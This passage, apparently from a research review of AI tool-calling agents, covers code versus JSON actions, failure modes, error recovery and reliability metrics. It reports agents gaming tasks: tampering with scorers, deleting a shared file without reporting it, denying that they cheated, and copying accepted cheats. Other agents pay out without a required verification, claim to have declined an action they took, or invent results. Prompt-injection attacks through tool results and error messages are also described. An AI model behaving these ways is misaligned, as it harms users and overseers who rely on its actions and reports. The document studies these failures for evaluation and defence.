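| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 81.9 | 94.2 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.1 | 80.3 | 82.7 | 92.3 | 80.6 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 | 96.2 | 90.4 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5 | 84.1 | 98.1 | 96.2 | 71.0 | 80.6 |

On the main test, code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models. The other three scored 20 to 27 points lower with code than with JSON, which brought the average over all 14 down to 77.0% for code, against 78.6% for JSON. Without those three, the averages are 82.3% for code and 78.0% for JSON.

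Most of the individual gains are small for a test of this size. The exceptions are GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra, which gained 10.6 points each, more than three standard errors. These two also had unusually low JSON scores, well below the 81.9% that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reached with JSON, and code brought them only slightly above that level. Their gains may therefore come partly from difficulty with JSON on this benchmark.

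The three models that did worse with code wrote `\n`, the two characters that represent a line break inside a string, where the script needed an actual line break, so Python rejected the script. This is why GPT-4.1 fell from 81.9% to 62.1%. The prompt had told the models to use real line breaks, but the script had to fit inside a shell command, which was itself an argument of a tool call, so the escaping could go wrong in more than one place. In an ordinary agent loop, the model would have read the error message and could have tried again, but here the run ended after one script.

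Patel and colleagues conclude that the results depend on model generation, with code working for newer models. But GPT-5.4-mini had the problem even though it came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, which didn't. On the chains, GPT-5.4-mini did better with code than with JSON, possibly because the model passes the script directly to a Python tool in the published examples from that test, without the shell command. GPT-4.1 still failed on that test.

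Code also did worse on requests that need several independent calls, scoring 14.1 points below JSON on average in the benchmark's two main parallel categories. The line-break problem could explain nearly all of this, since a script with several calls usually has several lines. Across all 128 parallel entries, including those from real users, the 14 models together lost about 220 correct answers by switching to code, and the three models with the line-break problem lost about 219 over the whole test.

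### Chains, large batches and crowded contexts

The functions in this benchmark only return the arguments they receive, so no real result passes from one call to the next. One chain requires the circumference of a circle with radius 7, then the perimeter of a square whose side equals that circumference. In the published run, the script calls the circumference function, discards the result and calculates 2 × π × 7 itself for the second call. The test therefore shows whether a model can write the right arguments, but not whether it can use what a tool returns. The test may also favor code, because a script can do the arithmetic in Python while a JSON agent has to work out the numbers without a calculator.

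Even so, code was ahead on chains for six models and behind for seven. With code, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 15 points and Haiku 4.5 lost 15. Patel and colleagues write that code matched or beat JSON for all five Anthropic models in every additional test, but their own tables contradict this. They also report that code led by 18.8 points on chains of at least 12 calls, but only 10 of the 52 entries have more than 12. Code was faster on chains for every model except GPT-5, but used 1.5 times as many input tokens.

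A further test had 32 entries that each required 7 to 48 independent calls. Ten models made all the calls in both formats. GPT-5 had the largest difference, scoring 71.9% with JSON and 96.9% with code. Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out JSON calls at between 70 and 72 calls, and at 100 it failed every entry, while its scripts still made all the calls. GPT-5.6-Sol made 100 JSON calls without a mistake, so the limit isn't inherent to JSON. Scripts used fewer tokens than JSON once a task needed more than about 26 calls.

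To test crowded contexts, Patel and colleagues first gave the models only the relevant functions, then added unrelated ones to make 128. Average accuracy fell by 2.3 points with JSON and rose by 5.5 points with code. The irrelevant functions are unlikely to have helped, and most of the rise comes from the three models with the line-break problem. Without those models, the rise is 0.6 points. With 128 functions, JSON was still more accurate on average, at 81.3% against 78.1% for code.

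The researchers also tested models that had to find the functions by browsing files. With 128 functions, accuracy fell by 32 points, to about 22%. The agent in Anthropic's 98.7% demonstration found its tools in a similar way, though the details may differ. Loading fewer definitions saves tokens only if the agent can still find the right ones.

### When tools return real results

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested three open models on tasks where later steps depend on what earlier calls return. The tools belonged to a simulated company with 12 servers for functions such as billing, inventory and calendars. A program checked the final state of the servers, so an agent couldn't succeed just by writing plausible calls. Rai decided on the main analysis before running the 119 test tasks.

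| Model | JSON (%) | Code (%) | Code without return formats (%) | Tokens with JSON | Tokens with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6 | 89.1 | 66.4 | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 36.1 | 55.5 | 16.0 | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Code actions reduced token use by 70% to 90% for Qwen, Nemotron and Gemma. They also increased success for Qwen and Nemotron, but Gemma's small improvement could be due to chance, especially since the 119 tasks come from only 21 templates.

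The function descriptions for the code agents included what each tool returns. When Rai removed this information, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with code than with JSON. A JSON agent sees the format of a result before it has to use it, but a code agent has to name the right field, like `travel_limit` in the expenses example, before its script runs. This could also distort other comparisons, because a poor score for code may only mean that the developer left out the return formats.

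Some of the token saving again came from tool definitions, since the JSON agents read all 42 on every turn and the code agents searched for the ones they needed. Rai therefore also tested both formats after a small model had selected the relevant tools. The code agents still used 62% to 72% fewer tokens, and their success rate was 7 to 16 points higher. This is better evidence that the action format itself makes a difference, although the code agents could fall back on JSON calls in this setup.

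With real MCP tools, how much code helps seems to depend on the task. In *HyperTool*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to call tools one at a time or from blocks of code, using the same training tasks for both. On 153 test tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 20.9% with single calls and 33.3% with code, and the 32-billion-parameter model solved 24.2% and 35.3%. With code, the smaller model solved 19 more tasks, 12 of them in financial analysis, where it also used 78% fewer tokens. On web search, it solved only one more task and used 60% more tokens.

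Du and colleagues limited each run to 50 tool calls. If a whole block of code counted as one call, the code agents could use their tools far more often, much as CodeAct benefited from the turn limit in its original test.

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi et al., 2026) also used real MCP servers, but with GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-4.1. Language models rated the results of both formats similar in quality, and code took fewer turns, fewer tokens and usually less time. Code did worse on some of the four tasks that involved three servers, typically because the script left out a condition that a step-by-step agent could have added after seeing a result. Step-by-step agents also sometimes did better on tasks that involved reading and summarizing text, such as those on Wikipedia or Reddit.

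For coding agents, the choice seems to affect cost more than success. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI either their usual tools, a shell with tools for reading files, or a single tool for running code. They used 93 computation tasks and 100 software bugs, with three runs of each. Success rates with the code tool were within three points of those with the cheaper of the other two setups:

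| Task and agent | Change in success (points) | Change in cost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, Claude Code | 0.0 | −24.6 |
| Computation, Codex | +2.5 | −6.7 |
| Bug fixing, Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4 |
| Bug fixing, Codex | +0.3 | −19.9 |

Only the two large savings are statistically significant. On bug fixing, Codex saved money by combining several lookups in one script and limiting how much text they returned. Claude Code had to write a script for every file edit instead of using its editing tool, which increased its output by 40%. All the agents could already run code through a shell, so Yang and colleagues tested whether the other tools are still useful, not whether code is better than JSON.

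### Permissions, side effects and injected instructions

A script can do things no one planned for, so it is harder to run safely than a fixed set of tools. *wasm agent*, which presents a prototype coding agent, points out that the shell in ordinary coding agents has full access to files, the network and environment settings. A shell is difficult to restrict reliably, so the prototype runs only WebAssembly, a code format designed to be isolated from the rest of the computer.

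Developers who don't use a hosted service have to build and monitor a sandbox themselves or run the model's code inside their own application. Anthropic describes the second option as the easiest to set up, but it means running untrusted code without isolation.

Even a good sandbox doesn't limit what a script does through its tools. A faulty loop could order four phones, and an expenses script that mistakenly counted laptops as travel could email all its warnings before the model detected the error.

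In the hosted services, each call to a developer's own tool still passes through the developer's application, which can check it or ask a person for approval. OpenAI advises developers to include these safeguards for high-impact actions and to use direct calls by default for anything that changes data or needs approval. It also recommends making tools safe to repeat. A script may stop waiting for a slow tool that later completes the action. If the model repeats the call, the agent could pay the same bill twice.

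Another risk is *prompt injection*, in which a web page, file or tool result contains instructions that the agent follows as if they came from the user. Code can reduce this risk, because the model never reads the text that a script filters out. But code can also increase the risk, because a carelessly written script may run text from a tool as part of a command. Felendler and colleagues identified 16 types of attack on agents that call tools from code, and demonstrated four of them with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Some of the attacks work through error messages, which the model reads when it rewrites a failed script.

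There is little evidence on whether such attacks succeed more often with code than with JSON. In a pilot by Rai with one model and six tasks, attacks succeeded in 14.8% of runs with JSON and 9.3% with code, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Felendler and colleagues recommend running scripts in an isolated container, checking the code before it runs, and checking its results before the agent acts on them.

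## How agents fail during a run

Yao and colleagues sorted ReAct's failures by kind, such as reasoning errors and unhelpful searches. Knowing where in the loop a run went wrong also helps developers repair an agent. In each cycle, the agent can make errors in reading its situation, choosing an action, writing a valid call, interpreting the result or deciding whether to stop. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that several research groups had independently arrived at similar categories.

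### Five points of failure

An agent can misread its situation before it uses any tool. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to cancel a flight and rebook it, with contradictory instructions for the rebooking. Seven of the 17 models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction.

An agent that understands its task can still choose the wrong action. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) compares two runs of the same model, GLM-4.6, on a task about GitHub milestones. One run fetched the data, wrote a file and finished in six steps. The other made the same first five choices but then fetched a web page instead of writing the file. It made 32 more calls to tools that successful runs rarely use, and never wrote the file.

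Agents sometimes form a tool call incorrectly, as in the scripts with wrongly escaped line breaks. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, in which agents answered questions about factory welds. Some passed invented arguments to a tool that takes none, received error messages and answered anyway. When a request leaves out a required value, models also tend to make up a plausible one instead of asking, according to a study that Albayaydh and colleagues review.

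Agents in the weld test also misinterpreted results. An agent had to load a weld before reading its data, and the reading tools always returned data for the last weld loaded. When asked to pick one of eight welds, some agents loaded all eight at once and then named the first on the list. Their readings probably all described the last weld, so the eight values would have been equal. Two of the questions told the agent to settle ties by list order, which may explain why these agents named the first weld.

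Finally, an agent may continue when it should stop. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave a coding agent tasks that involved fetching data from a service that refused access. The only correct response was to report the problem, but in three of six runs with Qwen3-32B the agent wrote a result file, whose contents it must have invented.

### How errors accumulate

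Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, the errors are independent, and any error ruins the run. Its chance of completing 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If the agent catches half of its errors and repairs them at once, the effective error rate falls to 0.5% per step, and the chance rises to

$$0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$$

To complete 90% of such runs, it would have to catch about nine in ten errors.

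Real errors are not independent. In Lee's data, a call to an unusual tool made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be to an unusual tool too. Unusual calls are not necessarily errors, but the figure can serve as an illustration. If errors clustered this closely while their average rate stayed at 1%, about 46% of runs would contain none, instead of 37%. The remaining runs would each contain more errors and be harder to rescue.

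The error rate can also rise as a run gets longer. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2025 study of web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% on short tasks to below 10% when the same tasks were embedded in a longer history. The information was still in the context, but the agents lost track of the goal or repeated themselves.

Agents can recover from some errors. A coding agent can read an error message and fix its script, but an agent that has cancelled a flight may be unable to get the seat back. Repairs usually take extra steps, which can also go wrong, and the agent may have based later work on the mistake before noticing it.

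### Deviation from the usual tools

The arithmetic applies to an agent that can do every step but sometimes makes a mistake. Other agents fail because they can't do the task. Lee separates the two cases using published runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in applications such as Gmail, Notion and BigQuery. The 22 models each attempted every task three times, with the same instructions and starting conditions.

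| Outcome of the three runs | Model-task pairs | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All succeeded | 286 | 12.5 |
| Some succeeded | 515 | 22.5 |
| All failed | 1,485 | 65.0 |

Lee treats the mixed outcomes as unreliability, because the model has shown that it can do the task, and the consistent failures as inability. Three runs are too few to separate the two cleanly. A model with a 20% chance of success fails three times in a row about half the time, so some of the 1,485 pairs are also cases of unreliability.

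For the mixed pairs, Lee asked what distinguishes a model's successful runs from its failed ones. The measure compares the set of tools $T$ that a run used with the usual set $C$, which contains every tool that appears in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families:

$$A = \frac{|T \cap C|}{|T \cup C|}$$

In the GitHub task, $C$ has three tools: one fetches data, one writes a file and one declares the task done. A run that used only these three would score 1. A run that only fetched the data and a web page would score 1/4, because it used one of the three usual tools and one other. The order of the calls doesn't matter.

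Successful runs matched a task's usual set of tools more closely than failed runs of the same model on the same task, scoring 0.060 higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that a difference of this size goes with a 5.3-point higher chance of success. The difference is small, since a run that uses all ten of a task's usual tools and one more scores 0.09 below a perfect match. In about 40% of the model-task pairs with both successful and failed runs, the successful runs were no closer to the usual set than the failed ones.

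Lee describes this as a natural experiment showing that deviation causes failure. The model and task are the same within each pair, so differences between models or tasks can't explain the result. But chance affects the whole run, not only the choice of tools. A model that misunderstood the request might both use odd tools and fail, and Lee acknowledges that the data can't rule out a hidden cause of this kind.

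The influence could also run the other way. A run that fails early never reaches the usual final steps, so its set lacks tools such as the one that writes the file. The timing fits this explanation. The gap was 0.012 halfway through the runs, 0.015 after three quarters and 0.039 at the end (this part of the analysis used slightly fewer pairs). Lee attributes the pattern to gradual drift, but more than half of the gap appeared in the last quarter. The failed GitHub run doesn't look like gradual drift either, since it went wrong at step 6 of about 38.

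Unusual calls can also follow one another for a harmless reason. An agent that needs to read five web pages may call the same unusual tool five times in a row.

Lee proposes checking runs after 75% of their steps and restarting the third that match the usual tools least, and estimates that this would raise the success rate of those runs from 44.9% to 53.7%. The estimate assumes that a restarted run would match the usual tools as well as a successful one does. An ordinary new attempt at one of the mixed pairs succeeds about 49% of the time, so a plain restart would probably gain only half as much. To test the idea properly, Lee suggests copying a run at the 75% point, letting one copy continue and steering the other back toward the usual tools.

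### Calls that take effect but report an error

In Toolathlon, agents called a failed tool again after about 47% of errors. Retrying is risky when the action succeeded despite the error. For example, an agent may pay a bill twice if the first payment goes through but the call times out before the confirmation arrives.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) studied this problem in a simulator. A tool call changes the outside world from a state $S$ to a state $S'$ and returns a response $r$. The agent reads only $r$, which may not match the change. The simulator could make a call time out, show the agent an outdated state, carry out only part of an action, or reject a call because another process had changed the data.

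Their remedy is a wrapper around each tool that checks the outside state before it repeats a call:

```
send the call with key k
while the response is unclear and retries remain:
    wait, then check whether the change has happened
    if it has: report success
    if it has not: send the call again with key k
```

The key $k$ lets a service that supports it recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once. The check has to cover the whole intended result, because a check that only looked for an invoice row would accept a row with no amount.

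The researchers tested the wrapper with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model, on two tasks. One was to activate a customer account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. Each figure comes from 25 runs:

| Task | Fault level | Success: plain retry (%) | Success: check first (%) | Duplicates: plain retry (%) | Duplicates: check first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
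| Customer | Medium | 84 | 100 | 44 | 16 |
| Customer | High | 64 | 100 | 72 | 20 |
| Invoice | Low | 100 | 100 | 32 | 0 |
| Invoice | Medium | 96 | 96 | 52 | 16 |
| Invoice | High | 96 | 100 | 76 | 20 |

At the high level, where 35% of calls timed out after taking effect, the check reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions to 20% on both tasks, from 76% on the invoice task and 72% on the other. A success rate alone can be misleading, because plain retries on the invoice task reached the right final state in 96% of runs but duplicated actions in 76%.

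The comparison somewhat favors the wrapper because the plain agent was instructed to retry without checking. Most of the benefit seems to come from the check, not from the retry that may follow. In a separate test on the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the full method and 58% for plain retries. The difference between 80% and 72% may well be chance, but retries plausibly add some risk, because a check that reads outdated data can trigger another unnecessary call.

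### How an error message reaches the model

Even an accurate error message helps only if the model responds to it correctly. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary outage, correct the argument if it was wrong, and stop and tell the user if the service denies access. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters to see whether the way the message reaches the model affects which response it chooses.

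Normally the error appears only in the tool's result. When it did, five of the six models in the first study each retried the call after at most 37% of temporary failures. When the researchers moved the error into a note in the user's message, those five models nearly always took the right action after temporary and correctable errors. Adding a sentence of advice to the tool result, such as that a retry should work, also helped most models.

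However, moving the error also removed the failed call from the history, which had a serious side effect on Llama models. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B after errors it could not fix:

| Delivery of the error | Stopped correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| In the tool result only | 95 |
| Failed call removed, note and advice in the earlier user message | 2 |
| Failed call kept, note and advice in a new user message | 100 |

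The last two rows used the same note and advice, so the difference must come from how the note was delivered. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, even an explicit order not to call any more tools had no effect in 60 attempts, while a new user message after the failed call made it stop in 59 of 60. Excluding the two Llama models, the two forms with a note worked equally well on average. The new user message is a safe default for a mixed set of models, though not the best form for every model.

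Woo and colleagues then built this form into an *inference engine*, the software that runs a model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool faults, the engine raised success on visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It produced no measurable gain on Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 longer tasks. The effect was limited partly because the engine has to infer the type of error from its wording. It gave the right advice for only 30% of ToolMaze's visible errors and no advice for most of the others. A program given the type of every fault did 17 to 19 points better than the engine.

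In the coding tasks where the service refused access, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the new form and never invented a result. These tests used small and medium-sized open models that always chose their most likely output, so the effect on current leading models could be different. The advice to retry is safe only for actions that can be repeated without harm, which excludes many payments and messages.

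### Acting when the agent should decline

Sometimes an agent should not act even though every tool works. AgentAbstain, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests whether agents recognize such cases, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ only in one detail, which makes the action wrong in one of them. In one pair, the agent must confirm that a legal document is the approved 2024 version and then summarize it. In the altered task, the file is marked 2024 but the official register lists 2025, so the agent should decline or ask for clarification.

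An agent passes a pair only if it acts in one task and declines in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that guesses at random can't exceed 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. Across all models, agents acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but declined correctly in only 59.1% of those that did not. Newer models have since replaced these and may score higher.

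The failures differ in how much harm they do. In 17.8% of the tasks they should have declined, agents withheld the action but never explained that there was a problem. In 19.7% they went ahead without objecting. In the rarest and probably worst outcome, at 2.6%, the agent took the action and then told the user it had declined.

When the warning sign appeared only during the run, 74% of failures came after the agent had received it in a tool result. Similarly, the acting-only agent retrieved the date 2007 but still accepted the claim that the film was from 2010.

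Some agents also went ahead without a safeguard the task required. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 wrote that the tool for verifying a transfer was missing, then sent $500 anyway. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000, and the payment failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money. The bank tool evidently checked the balance but not whether anyone had authorized the payment, so an agent can't rely on such a tool to reject unauthorized payments.

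Models that performed tasks better were not reliably better at judging when to decline. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved at declining, but in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models got better at acting and worse at declining. These results depend partly on what counts as a correct refusal, and language models both wrote the tasks and judged the replies, though three human annotators rated 94% to 98% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed.

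### Cheating on the task

An agent can also complete a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

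In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This counts as cheating even though the agent did not manipulate a score, so this definition of cheating is broader than *reward hacking*, which usually means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
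|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences between models mean little. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also depend on which scenarios a tester chooses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

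### Model, scaffold or tools

A tester can find out which part of an agent caused a failure by changing one part and keeping the others the same. Ajenifujah and colleagues gave six models the same tools and weld questions. The three Claude models were right in all 18 of their attempts and GPT-4.1 in only seven, so the model made the difference. The researchers also examined 72 attempts in detail and attributed all 15 failures to the way the agent used its tools. But they calculated the correct answers from those same tools, so a wrong reading from a tool would have counted as right. The tools' design also contributed, because loading all eight welds at once would have done no harm if each reading tool had required the agent to name a weld.

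When agents fail to decline, the model seems to be the main cause. Open models declined less reliably than closed ones, and the gap remained when Liu and colleagues ran four of the models in different scaffolds. A scaffold can still prevent the damage, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment.

Woo and colleagues improved agents' recovery from errors without changing the model or its tools, so poor recovery is partly a scaffold problem. They also found failures caused by the inference engine rather than the model's decisions, though someone who saw only the scores would probably blame the model. On Loud/Quiet, one common engine could not read the tool calls that Llama 3.1 8B wrote, and two others rejected histories with several calls. With these engines, the model reached the correct final state in 34% to 41% of runs, compared with 81% to 85% in the researchers' own engine.

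A tool call can take effect but return an error because of a fault in the tool or the network. The agent can't detect this from the response alone, so the scaffold has to check whether the call took effect, or the tool has to recognize repeated requests.

Cheating depends on both the model and the scaffold. Gray Swan's rates differ between models that face the same scenarios, but what an agent reads also matters. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested six leading models in a setting where agents could see their teammates' work. When the shared record was empty and agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was still 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, compared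 with 32% among those that had seen only an empty record. A scaffold that shares every agent's work can therefore spread cheating among models that would otherwise cheat much less often.

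## Measuring reliability and comparing frameworks

Most benchmarks report an agent's average success rate, which can hide large differences in how dependable the agent is. Suppose two agents both score 50%. Agent A always solves the same half of the tasks and fails the rest, while agent B solves each task half the time. A developer can find out which tasks agent A handles and give it only those, but agent B could fail at any task, even one it has solved before.

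An agent's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

### Success in every attempt

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts at the same task. Their benchmark simulates customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. If the agent solves task $t$ with probability $p_t$ and there are $T$ tasks, then

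$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^k$$

For $k = 4$, agent A scores 0.5 on pass^k because it solves the same half of the tasks every time, while agent B scores $0.5^4 = 0.0625$. The more common *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, ranks the agents the other way around, with agent A still at 0.5 and agent B at $1 - 0.5^4 = 0.9375$. Pass@k is useful when a check can pick out the successful attempt, as unit tests can for code. In customer service, every attempt affects a real customer, so pass^k is the better measure.

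A tester doesn't know $p_t$ and has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, the unbiased estimate for that task is $\binom{c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$, the fraction of all groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. An agent that solves a task in four of five runs gets a pass^4 estimate of 1/5. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 0.41, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

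In 2024, GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks on average, and its pass^8, the chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25% on the retail tasks. Newer models are also inconsistent across attempts. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that change data in real software products, with no partial credit. Kimi-K3, the best of 11 models, solved 74% of the tasks on average over three attempts, 88% at least once and 59% all three times. GPT-5.5 solved 83% at least once and 58% all three times.

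These figures put Kimi-K3 between agents A and B. It solved 59% of the tasks every time, failed 12% every time, and had mixed results on the remaining 29%. If it had the same 74% chance on every task, it would have solved 40% every time and 98% at least once.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a different measure, *outcome consistency*, which is the average over tasks of

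$$(2p_t - 1)^2$$

Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0. An agent that solves each task 90% of the time scores 0.64 and has a pass^4 of 0.66.

Outcome consistency doesn't distinguish success from failure, so an agent that never solves anything also scores 1. It also comes out too high when the number of runs is small. If $\hat{p}$ is the success rate over $K$ runs, the expected score for a task is

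$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(2\hat{p} - 1)^2\bigr] = (2p - 1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

Agent B's expected score is therefore $1/K$, not 0. With five runs it is 0.2, because five coin flips can't split exactly evenly.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one aspect of reliability. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that τ-bench doesn't vary the conditions or inject faults. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University derived four dimensions of reliability from how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries define it. *Consistency* is whether repeated runs agree, and *robustness* is whether the agent copes with changed conditions. *Predictability* is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and *safety* is how much harm its rule violations could do.

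They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench. They left out the other 24 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

The agents attempted each task five times under the same conditions. Further runs used reworded instructions, altered data formats, or tools that failed with a probability of 20%. After finishing, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives the scores for all twelve metrics on a scale from 0 to 1:

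| Dimension | Metric | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | Same kinds of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency | Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Consistency | Same cost and time | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness | Changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
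| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Runs without violations | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Safety | Mildness of violations | 0.39 | 0.88 |

A robustness score is the accuracy under changed conditions divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90. Most agents handled tool faults and new formats well but lost more accuracy when the instructions were reworded. Users often vary their wording, for example by writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

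*Calibration* is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate, so the best agent's confidence was off by about seven percentage points on average. The worst score, 0.36, belongs to an agent with 17% accuracy. An agent with that accuracy would get nearly this score if it were about 80% sure of its answers.

*Discrimination* is the chance that a successful run has a higher confidence rating than a failed one, and guessing would score 0.5. Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA has not. An agent that succeeds about 80% of the time may give confidence ratings that average about 80% but are no higher for its correct answers than for its wrong ones, so a user can't use the ratings to decide which answers to check.

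The dashboard's consistency scores are higher than those in *New Paper*, an earlier post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan that put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. Part of the difference comes from a mistake in the original formula, which gave a task zero unless all its runs had the same outcome. The group corrected the formula after four readers pointed this out. It also stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers, which were on public websites and in a file the agents could open.

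### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average could hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well in 99% of its runs and causes serious harm in the other 1% would get a safety score of 0.99. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement. Including safety in the average would have raised all 15 overall scores.

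Their main conclusion is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy improved greatly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely changed on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

The dashboard figures partly support this. Across the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, so more accurate agents are nearly always more reliable too. The difference is in how much each improves:

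| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Comparing a gain of 63 points with one of 0.16 is somewhat unfair, because the reliability score could have risen by only 0.31. The error rate fell by 76% and the shortfall in reliability by about half, so reliability still improved less, but the difference is smaller than it looks from the raw gains.

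Nearly four-fifths of the gain in reliability comes from predictability, which Rabanser and colleagues measure with the *Brier score*:

$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the agent's confidence in run $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. If an agent always reports full confidence, this score equals its accuracy. An overconfident agent can therefore raise its predictability by solving more tasks, without getting better at recognizing its mistakes.

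Consistency has the opposite problem, since an agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time becomes more useful but less consistent. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 on outcome consistency, mostly because it consistently failed, while the lowest score, 0.55, went to an agent with 50% accuracy. Pass^k avoids this problem because it can't fall when an agent gets better at a task. Comparing pass^k over time would therefore better test whether dependable performance lags behind average performance.

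Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they could be wrong. If reliability kept improving at the same rate, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be reliable, but they think accuracy would have to reach at least 99.9% to ensure reliability in unsupervised, high-stakes work.

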